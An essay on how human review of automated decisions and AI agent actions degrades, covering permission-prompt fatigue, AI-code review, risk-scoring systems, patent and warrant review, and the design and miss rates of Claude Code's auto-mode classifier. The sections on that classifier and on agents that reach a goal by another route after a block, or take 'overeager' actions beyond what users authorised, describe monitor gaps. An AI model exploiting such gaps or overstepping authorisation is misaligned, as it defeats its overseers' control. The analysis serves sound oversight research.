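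Automation complacency depends on the machine's record rather than on how repetitive the prompts are. Someone who has watched an agent run fifty sensible commands has some evidence that the next will be sensible too, so they watch less closely. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People keep using both shortcuts because they usually work. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the more its operators' skills and grasp of the situation fade, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

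People miss a larger share of targets in a visual search when targets are rare, which Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005 as the low-prevalence effect. It can impair even a reviewer who still looks at every item. After a long run of finding nothing, the reviewer may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before objecting.

In Anthropic's test, all of these would lower the refusal rate, as would ordinary tiredness. By the fifty-first prompt, a tester has seen the same kind of box fifty times, watched the agent behave well fifty times and seen no dangerous commands. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to change one thing at a time, for example by redesigning the prompt halfway through for some testers, letting the agent make visible mistakes early for others, and showing a third group several dangerous commands instead of one.

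The right remedy depends on why the reviewer approves everything. A prompt that changes its appearance might counter habituation, but it wouldn't help when a user reads the command and trusts the agent anyway. Planting errors, as airports do, makes errors less rare and reminds the reviewer that the agent can fail. Improving the agent can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because they become rarer and the agent's better record gives the reviewer more reason to trust it.

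A process can become safer even as its reviewer becomes less attentive. Suppose the refund agent goes from making 20 bad decisions a day to two, and the clerk checks less carefully as a result, catching a fifth of them instead of half. The number of bad refunds paid falls from ten a day to fewer than two, but the shop now relies almost entirely on the agent to prevent them.

### Permission prompts in everyday use

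Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article. In March, Anthropic reported 93 percent. Growing carelessness could explain the difference, but so could a better agent or an influx of new users, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

The approval rate alone can't show how carefully users read, but the testers' catch rate allows a rough estimate. Suppose that 1 percent of prompts are for dangerous commands (an invented figure) and that real users catch 13.6 percent of these, as the testers did. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 are then for dangerous commands. Users refuse 300 prompts, but only about 14 of those refusals stop a dangerous command. About 86 of the 9,700 commands they approve are dangerous. The chance that a command is dangerous is therefore 1 percent before review and still about 0.9 percent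 after a user approves it.

The same users are far more critical when Claude Code presents a plan and asks whether to proceed, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people scrutinise some kinds of request and click through others. That seems right, but the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe actions, because a user can reject a safe plan that would build the wrong feature, or just to change a detail. Plans are also easier to judge than command prompts because they concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. Permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and many users are not security experts.

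Many Claude Code users avoid repeated approval requests by writing allow-rules, which give standing permission for every command of a given type. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands (instructions that control the computer directly). Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

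Some allow-rules are narrow and harmless, such as permission to run a code formatter. Others allow almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users allow any shell command, and that another 43 percent allow any program written in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the second kind of rule is about as permissive as the first. It isn't quite clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who have written a rule. Nearly half of active users have given a blanket permission if the figures cover everyone, and about a quarter have if they cover only those with a rule.

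Users can also switch off permission prompts altogether with a bypass mode, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start in it. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Gusto, a company whose engineers use Claude Code, adopted the classifier because tiredness with prompts was pushing them to bypass the checks completely.

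Each of these choices is an unusual step-down because a user makes it alone, for convenience, without a manager weighing the evidence and setting a date. The user probably makes it in the middle of a task, just after the latest of many interruptions, and it stays in force long after the task is finished. An allow-rule works as a filter that never again sends actions of its type to a person. In bypass mode, the session is fully autonomous unless the user happens to be watching the screen.

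Standing permissions also distort the approval rate, because it counts only the prompts that still appear. Users who silence the most routine commands should be left with more doubtful ones, and if they read those carefully, their approval rate should fall. The rate rose between March and August, although the users who silence prompts most readily may be the ones who approved everything, and no longer counting their approvals would lower it. An organisation that wants to know how much its staff oversee would therefore do better to start with their settings files.

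### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

Code review takes more time and skill than answering a permission prompt, which takes a second, and reviewers do it under their own names. In a pull request, someone proposes a change to a shared software project, and another person reads it and can approve it, request changes or leave comments. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied what happened to this kind of review when the proposals came from AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They followed 400 people on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, over about seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten such proposals, and together they had written 11,429 reviews.

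The researchers put each person's reviews in order and grouped them into ten stages, from the earliest reviews to the latest.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

These approval rates are far below 100 percent partly because most reviews in the data only comment, without approving or refusing. Among the reviews that did approve or refuse, the share of approvals rose from 71 percent in the earliest tenth to 88 percent in the latest.

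Pooling also gives the busiest reviewers the most weight. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews is more reliable, and shows a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Of the reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change.

Approval rates rose only for code from agents, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written proposals from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of the agents' proposals and 37.8 percent of the humans'. By June, the rate for humans had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents had risen to about ten points above that.

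The remaining possibility is that the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of its quality and that developers updated the agents during the period. The typical proposal did not get smaller, but it may have contained fewer mistakes. The researchers also fitted a model for each reviewer and found that approval tracked the number of reviews already done better than it tracked the date. This is limited evidence against the possibility, because each reviewer's count rises with the date, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

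Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, mainly because comments per review fell by 22 percent, and fell most among the people whose approval rates had risen most. They argue that a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This argument looks weak, because approvals, unlike comment-only reviews, do not have to contain a comment, so a shift towards approvals will tend to lower the count however carefully the person reads. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. And a reviewer who rationally trusts the agent would also put in less effort, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

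The time data are ambiguous too. The median delay between a proposal's opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time spent waiting in a queue, and the most likely explanation is a growing backlog. The increase is not evidence that people spent either more or less time reading.

The study shows that people who review a lot of agent-written code approve more of it as they go on. It is unclear whether they also miss more bugs. Finding out would require tracing defects later found in approved code, or planting defects in code under review. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams show each reviewer their own approval trend next to the defects found downstream, which would also produce the missing evidence.

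### Officials who agree with the score

Public agencies in Europe asked staff to approve computer-generated scores long before coding agents existed. The systems below use fairly simple formulas. In each, officials can change the result in at least one direction, but they hardly ever do.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A staff member asked each person 24 questions, a computer calculated the profile, and the staff member could change it before approving it. Staff changed the profile in fewer than 1 percent of cases, according to official data cited in Tarkowski's *Poland*, a survey of automated decisions in the country.

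GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. Many of them still let the computer decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes adjusted it to meet the person's expectations.

The official figure may also have missed some of the human judgment. Staff entered the answers from which the computer calculated the profile, so someone who wanted a different result could have entered a different answer, and the log would have shown an accepted score. The government dropped the system after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) explain in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* that the tribunal ruled on procedural grounds related to data protection, not on how closely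 staff had checked the profiles.

In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form of about 40 items, and the system produces a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95 percent of cases. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spanish officials gave about the same figure ten years later. An external audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, also gives 95 percent, though it may be repeating the 2014 study.

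If the figure has stayed at 95 percent, VioGén is poor evidence for gradual decay, because officers agreed with the score as often in 2014, seven years after the system's launch, as they did a decade later. The habit may have formed in the first few years, or agreement may have been high from the start. The Polish figure is a single number, so it can't show a trend.

Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, a prisoner's risk of reoffending. About a hundred staff act as validators, deciding whether the computed risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the prison official Jordi Camps says that validators' decisions match the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more". In *RisCanvi*, an article for the newspaper El País, Pascual (2021) cites Camps as saying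 that only 1 percent of results are changed. The two figures are compatible, but both are his estimates rather than published statistics.

The scores that staff readily accept are not especially accurate. *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit by the data consultancy Dribia, tracked what happened to prisoners after their assessments. Of those who went on to reoffend violently, the full version of RisCanvi had rated 72 percent as medium or low risk, and the short screening version 84 percent. The auditors attributed this partly to cut-offs that keep the false alarm rate low, and partly to how rare reoffending is in the data.

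More disagreement from validators might not have helped, however. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who make the prediction from the same 43 items do about as well as the algorithm. If so, a validator can add little without knowing something the form leaves out, such as that a prisoner's behaviour changed after a particular visit. An agreement rate doesn't show whether validators lacked such knowledge or had it and ignored it.

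The Star reports that about 8 percent of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14 percent of those it rated at low risk, later reported further harm. An officer who accepts a low score will therefore usually hear of no further harm, and each such case strengthens the habit of accepting. Yet since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

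Those deaths show that the score can fail terribly, but not how many of the failures an attentive officer could have spotted. They are also rare. A psychologist who has long been in charge of VioGén told AlgorithmWatch that about one woman in ten thousand is killed after reporting her partner. Most officers could accept every low score for a whole career without meeting such a case, and the low-prevalence effect predicts that people will miss cases this rare.

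Psychology probably explains only part of this habit, because the system also makes it harder to disagree. Drawing on Eticas's audit, Martínez Cristóbal (2026) reports in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* that officers may raise a VioGén score but not lower it. An officer who thinks a score is too high is therefore counted in the statistics as agreeing with it. Officers who want to raise a score have to write an additional report justifying the change.

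Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, also argues that an official who wrongly overrules the computer must answer for the mistake personally, whereas one who follows it can point to the protocol. This argument is based on how bureaucracies work, not on measurements. In VioGén, fear of blame could also encourage officers to raise the score, since nobody is likely to blame an officer for giving a woman too much protection. The work of writing the extra report is a more plausible reason for leaving the score alone. According to an account of the VioGén audit in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, officers raise the score in 5 percent of cases, and in fewer when they feel overworked.

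## What happens when reviewers get less time per item

Overwork can weaken review even without habit or misplaced trust, because checking each item takes time and a reviewer's day is limited. Suppose the refund clerk has six hours a day for reviewing, or 21,600 seconds.

| Requests in six hours | Time for each | What the clerk can do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 360 seconds | Read the order history and the correspondence, and compare them with the policy |
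| 600 | 36 seconds | Read a short request and glance at one other document |
| 18,000 | 1.2 seconds | Click |

At six minutes each, 60 a day is the limit for full review.

### A longer queue or a thinner review

Suppose 70 requests arrive each day. If the clerk spends six minutes on each, ten are left over every evening. After 100 working days the backlog is 1,000, and a new customer waits nearly 17 working days for an answer. If the clerk instead clears the queue every day, each request gets about 5 minutes and 9 seconds, and nothing seems to have gone wrong because there is no backlog.

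Customers complain about a backlog, and a manager can count it. The missing 51 seconds can only show up as bad refunds the clerk would otherwise have caught, and the shop may never find those. An organisation under pressure can therefore end up with thinner review without anyone choosing it. A brief surge does little harm, since the clerk can catch up later, but if requests keep arriving faster than the clerk can review them properly, either the backlog grows or the reviews get thinner.

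AI makes a lasting excess of items to review more likely because it makes them easier to produce. Naito cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The same thing can happen inside a company that runs many agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among its concerns.

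Hiring more reviewers helps for less time than one might expect. Let s be the reviewers' capacity divided by the present workload, and let g be the workload's yearly growth. If capacity stays fixed, the workload overtakes it after t years, where:

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

An office with twice the review capacity it needs will use up the spare capacity in 2.6 years if its workload grows by 30 percent a year. Each doubling of its staff adds another 2.6 years, and halving the growth rate to 15 percent extends the original 2.6 years to five. Naito shows that hiring a fixed number of extra reviewers each year delays the shortfall but can't prevent it, because the workload grows exponentially while capacity grows linearly.

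The argument assumes that review capacity can't compound too, which is doubtful because AI tools could speed up reviewers as quickly as they make submitters more productive. Naito replies that someone accountable would have to check the AI's checks, so human time would still be scarce. That is true if the law or the institution requires a person to judge every item. It is less convincing where the aim is to stop as many errors as possible, because Anthropic's classifier stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

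### Capping the flow into review

Naito proposes limiting what enters review instead of letting reviewers speed up. The proposal is meant for institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals. The institution fixes the total time its reviewers spend, say 100 hours a week. Reviewers take items in order, give each the time it needs and leave the rest for the following week. Overload then produces a visible queue without lowering the quality of each review.

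A cap on hours doesn't stop the queue from growing, so the institution also verifies identities and limits how many submissions each person may make. Anyone who wants to exceed the allowance, or to submit something unusually long and complex, has to wait. In Naito's illustration, the submitter waits in an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's complexity score to a threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold requires sixteen hours of waiting. Naito rejects fees because a rich applicant could pay any fee that a poor one could afford. Nobody judges the content at this stage, since that would use up the reviewers' time or require an AI whose judgments someone would have to check.

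The waiting room has serious drawbacks, and Naito advises against it as it stands. It would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office. Rich applicants could hire others to wait for them. If a submission is worth 10,000 and hiring someone to wait costs 30 an hour, even a submission at twice the threshold would be worth making until the basic wait exceeded 166 hours. Many institutions also have a legal duty to decide within a reasonable time, and a limit on filings would be much harder to justify for courts, where access is a right.

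The benefit is modest even in simulation. Naito ran 100,000 simulations with growth rates and other values drawn from assumed ranges. In the median run, hiring alone kept the workload within capacity until year five, and the full scheme did so until year eight. If submitters learned to game the complexity score within about six years, the scheme lost its advantage in most runs. By year ten, half of all demand exceeded capacity under the full scheme, compared with 82 percent under hiring alone.

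Nobody has tried the whole scheme, so these results only show what follows from the assumptions. The limit on submissions per person looks like the soundest part. In the simulations it never did worse than hiring alone, provided running it took nothing away from the reviewers. Its obvious weakness is that people limited to two submissions will put more into each one, which AI makes easy.

A company that runs its own agents has a simpler option because it controls how much work reaches its reviewers. When reviewers fall behind, a software team can start fewer coding agents without making anyone wait in an office.

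### Patent examiners after a promotion

It is hard to show that less time makes review worse, because the reviewers with the least time often differ in experience or handle different items. The US patent office offers an unusually good test because it sets the hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts them by roughly 10 to 15 percent with each promotion up the civil-service pay scale. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to see what happens when the same person gets less time for the same kind of work.

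A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to check whether an invention is new and would not have been obvious to a specialist. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse must grant one. Granting a patent also requires almost no written justification. Examiners with less time will therefore probably grant more patents by mistake.

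Frakes and Wasserman collected more than a million patent applications that some 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so examiners don't start receiving better inventions when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman compare each examiner with that same examiner at other pay grades, so the results can't be explained by the office promoting more lenient people.

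| Pay grade | Hours for a simple field (compound tools) | Hours for a complex field (AI) | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, adjusted for years of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
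| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Across the whole period the office granted 68 percent of applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. The pattern over time also fits a shortage of hours better than growing carelessness. Grant rates jump at a promotion and then fall gradually while the examiner stays at the new grade, as if examiners slowly learned to work within the shorter time. Grant rates don't rise when examiners get pay rises within a grade, which leave their hours unchanged.

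The main rival explanation is weaker supervision. Examiners at the top two steps in the table sign some or all decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so they might grant more because nobody checks them. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, where formal supervision stays the same, although supervisors may check less closely as an examiner gains rank. Frakes and Wasserman found better evidence in the kinds of objections examiners raised. To argue that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than raising other objections. After promotions, obviousness made up a smaller share of objections, and examiners contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted. An examiner who was just slacking would have less reason to drop the most time-consuming objections in particular.

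The extra grants would not be a problem if examiners had been too strict before, so Frakes and Wasserman tested the quality of the extra patents. They looked at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents from GS-14 examiners were seven percentage points less likely to be granted in both Europe and Japan than patents from GS-7 examiners.

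A seven-point drop in the average suggests that the extra patents were very poor. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of every 100 applications before the promotions and 70 after them, and the share of those patents that would also be granted in Europe and Japan falls from 48 to 41 percent. That is about 29 patents both before (60 × 0.48) and after (70 × 0.41), so the ten extra patents include almost none that both foreign offices would grant. The starting levels are illustrative, and people who apply on three continents aren't typical applicants, so the true share could well be higher than zero. A refusal in Japan also doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. But the numbers would have to be quite different for the extra patents to be as good as the rest.

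Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, they later estimated that extra examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation. By those estimates, shorter reviews cost more overall than longer ones.

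These examiners still had ten hours or more per application, far more than anyone at a refund desk. Time pressure can evidently weaken even a review that is far from automatic approval.

The patent office is again giving examiners less time per application. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says the backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The office responded by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and giving them more AI search tools. Datta and Shinbashi (2026), two patent lawyers, report that from October 2025 examiners had to meet 100 percent of their production goal, up from 95 percent. An examiner who used to do exactly 95 percent would have about 5 percent less time per application, a third to a half of the cut that comes with a promotion.

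By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, although the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11 percent since January 2025. The patent office (USPTO) said in April that it was reducing the backlog "while improving quality", but examiners and former officials told GAO they feared the opposite. GAO had reported in 2025 that the office changed its staff appraisals to put more weight on quality but never evaluated whether quality improved. The smaller backlog doesn't show who is right, since faster but worse review would also reduce it. Comparing new grants with decisions in Europe and Japan, as Frakes and Wasserman did, would be more informative.

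### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. An officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it gives a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, studied this review in Utah, where the whole process runs through an electronic system. They obtained all 33,465 electronic applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges and magistrates from March 2017 to January 2020. The system recorded when the judge opened each affidavit, how long they spent on it and when they decided.

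Judges approved over 93 percent of applications at the first attempt and over 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

Three minutes may be enough to read a short affidavit, so de Figueiredo and colleagues compared the time each affidavit was open with its length and complexity. A judge who had an affidavit open for less time than it takes to read can't have read all of it. At 250 words a minute, three minutes is enough to read 750 words, with no time left to think about them. They conclude that judges skimmed, or didn't read in full, at least half of the warrants they approved. The true share could be higher, because the time an affidavit was open includes any time the judge spent on something else, such as a phone call.

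*Unwarranted Warrants?* also tests the explanations that judges offered in interviews. Drunk-driving warrants arguably need less analysis than others. Some affidavits repeat the same passages or contain language that a judge can safely skip, and a judge who sees an application for the second time has already read most of it. The finding held after the researchers allowed for each of these explanations.

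They nevertheless reject the view that judges approve everything without looking. Roughly one application in twenty was approved only after being resubmitted at least once, so somebody had objected to the earlier version. Judges in the same district also differed, in some cases by 15 or 20 percentage points in approval rate and by a factor of seven in review time. Pure rubber-stamping would not have produced these differences. But a minority of careful judges among many careless ones could have, and an application that reached a careless judge would have received little review.

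The researchers read a random subsample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, some that rested on uncorroborated evidence and some with important errors that the judge had missed. The study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the applications were bad.

Closer reading would still miss some of the worst warrants. In 2020, Louisville police shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home while carrying out a search warrant. A judge had approved that warrant and four others in twelve minutes, and investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain it. A slower judge might have noticed how little evidence the affidavit offered for such a forceful entry, but could not easily have told from reading it that officers were lying.

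Overload doesn't explain Utah's three-minute median very well. Spread evenly, 33,465 applications among 120 judges over almost three years come to about eight per judge per month, or under three hours' work at twenty minutes each. The load is surely uneven, with some judges on call at night or approving warrants between hearings, and all of them have other cases to decide. Still, Utah's courts could probably find time to read warrants properly if they made it a priority.

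The Utah figures also don't show that review has got faster. In a 1985 study that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds. The places and methods differ, but brief review of warrants clearly isn't a product of electronic systems or AI. A new form of oversight can be cursory from the start, and a reformer who looks only for decline will miss that.

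### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

At the American health insurer Cigna, a program called PxDx compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, the claim goes through automatically. If it isn't, the program puts the claim in a batch for denial, and a company doctor signs the batch. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and use medical expertise. Internal documents obtained by ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

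The program let doctors deny claims in bulk, so the average probably doesn't mean that anyone looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. It comes to 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 denials. In early 2022, Cigna allotted four minutes to a prior authorisation, in which a doctor decides before treatment whether the insurer will pay, according to its internal dashboards. At that rate, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly sixty doctors working full time for the two months.

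Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that even four minutes was too short to do the cases well. Her account appeared in a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which the campaign group PNHP republished.

Cigna replied that the system lets it pay providers quickly and gives its doctors more time for complex reviews, and that a denial shouldn't cost patients anything extra if their provider is in its network. In a 2023 interview on PBS News Weekend, the ProPublica reporter Maya Miller responded that the system does approve some claims automatically, but that the story was about the ones it denies. Speed is a good argument for the approvals, because patients have no reason to object to a quick approval, but it doesn't explain why a doctor should sign a refusal on medical grounds without opening the file.

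Two members of Cigna health plans have sued the company in federal court in California. They allege that Cigna breached state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations are true.

Having less time can make reviewers either more lenient or stricter. Patent examiners who lack time grant too many patents, while Cigna's doctors denied insurance claims in bulk. In both cases, the hurried reviewer gives the answer that takes the least work. An examiner has to write reasons for a refusal but hardly any for a grant, and a Cigna doctor could refuse thousands of claims without opening a file. Anyone who designs a review step should therefore ask which answer is easiest to give and who suffers if it is wrong.

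In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that about one in ten of the identifications was wrong. If so, checking only that the target was a man would have missed every man the system had wrongly marked.

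The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure is one officer's anonymous recollection, and there is no published log to confirm or refute it. It therefore deserves less weight as a measurement than the Utah timestamps or Cigna's internal documents, even though the stakes are far higher.

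### More code than reviewers can read

Writing code takes much less work with AI agents, but on many teams a person still reviews each change. In July 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, published figures from the work logs of more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, and reviewing each one took 91 percent longer.

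The figures come from the company's own customers and show a correlation, so the heavy users may have been growing quickly for other reasons. AI coding tools have also improved greatly since then, so the load on reviewers is probably larger today. Such logs usually count the time a change spends waiting as well as the time someone spends reading it, so the longer reviews don't mean more careful reading. If a team merges twice as many changes and its reviewers have the same hours as before, each change gets half as much of their time on average, even if it takes longer to get through review.

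Time to merge is therefore a poor measure of review quality. It rises when changes queue up, and it can fall either because a team has hired more reviewers or because reviewers have started approving changes without reading them. Delays and approval rates can also rise together, as they did among the GitHub reviewers Yu and colleagues followed.

### Do simple items need less time?

A reviewer who averages little time per item is sometimes still giving each one enough, because most items are simple. Suppose that 480 of the refund clerk's 600 daily requests are for small sums with a matching receipt and need 15 seconds each, and that the other 120 need two minutes each. The clerk can give every request the time it needs in exactly six hours, at an average of 36 seconds per request.

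Easier applications can't explain Frakes and Wasserman's results. The patent office already gives examiners more than twice as many hours for applications in complex fields as for those in simple ones, and because applications are randomly assigned, they don't become easier when an examiner is promoted. Grant rates still rose with promotion in all 37 technical fields they examined, apart from dips after the earliest promotions in a few. Easy warrants explain some of the quick approvals in Utah, but after allowing for simple categories and repeated text, the researchers still found that judges hadn't fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

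PxDx is a harder case. Checking whether a diagnosis is on a list is simple, and a program does it better than a doctor. If the law required only that check, 1.2 seconds would be more than enough. But regulators expected a doctor to search the patient's records for a reason the patient needed a treatment that the list didn't cover. Reviewers who call an item simple may be describing only the part of the job they still do.

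The shop can check the claim against the times in the clerk's log. If every request takes 36 seconds, the clerk isn't separating the easy requests from the difficult ones, and the difficult ones get less than a third of the time they need.

Even good sorting can miss fraud, because the clerk has to decide whether a request is simple before reading it closely. A fraudster who knows this will ask for a small sum and attach a matching receipt.

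## Exception-only review and the cases it never shows

A shop that can't spend six minutes reviewing every refund request can use a filter to choose which ones to review. The filter scores each request, and the shop pays those below the threshold without review. A fraudster who submits a small claim with a matching receipt is trying to score below that threshold.

The clerk can stop a bad refund only if the filter flags it, so the two catch rates multiply:

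overall catch rate = filter's catch rate × clerk's catch rate on flagged items

The shop's filter flags 50 refund requests a day, including 12 of the 20 bad ones, so the clerk can catch at most 60 percent of the bad requests. Lowering the threshold raises that limit but gives the clerk more requests to review. Suppose the clerk has nine minutes per request and catches 10 of the 12. If the shop lowers the threshold until the filter flags 200 requests, including 16 bad ones, the clerk has under two and a half minutes for each. If the clerk then catches only half of the 16, that is eight bad requests, two fewer than before.

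People who review only flagged items cannot tell how many errors the filter misses. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses software that checks every outpatient prescription against a set of rules. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* that in early 2024 the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of mometasone, a nasal spray. In April, pharmacists rewrote the dosage rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022.

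Doctors had presumably been prescribing similar doses before the software began flagging them. About 85 percent of the flagged prescriptions were not issued as written, which suggests that most doctors agreed with the correction or found it easier to accept than to dispute. The study doesn't show whether the earlier doses harmed anyone.

### How auto mode filters an agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that now replaces most permission prompts, is one of the better-documented filters. In the original design, which Anthropic described in March 2026, an allow-list first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and commands the user has given standing permission to run. Edits to files inside the project folder also go through, because the user can inspect and undo them later.

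Everything else, including most commands that delete things or use the network, goes to the classifier. It first makes a fast yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If this check blocks an action, the same model reasons about it in a slower second check and may clear it. This saves time because most actions pass the fast check.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The agent therefore can't argue for approval, and hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier has no evidence of whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

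When the program blocks an action, it usually gives the agent a reason, and the agent tries another way. The program goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the March version, a session with no user to ask ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in such a session now continues without the blocked action.

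OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar system. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count for 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 ran without review inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three reached a person. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

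### What the two checks catch and miss

Anthropic measured auto mode's errors on three samples. The "overeager" actions in the table are the agent's attempts to help that went beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting a project's shared branches when asked to clean up old ones.

| Error | Sample | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
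| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose that 10,000 actions reach the classifier and that 100 of them are bad (an invented figure). If the bad ones resemble the 52 overeager cases, the checks give these results:

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Good actions flagged, of 9,900 | 842 | 40 |
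| Bad actions flagged, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| All actions flagged | 935 | 123 |
| Bad actions missed | 7 | 17 |

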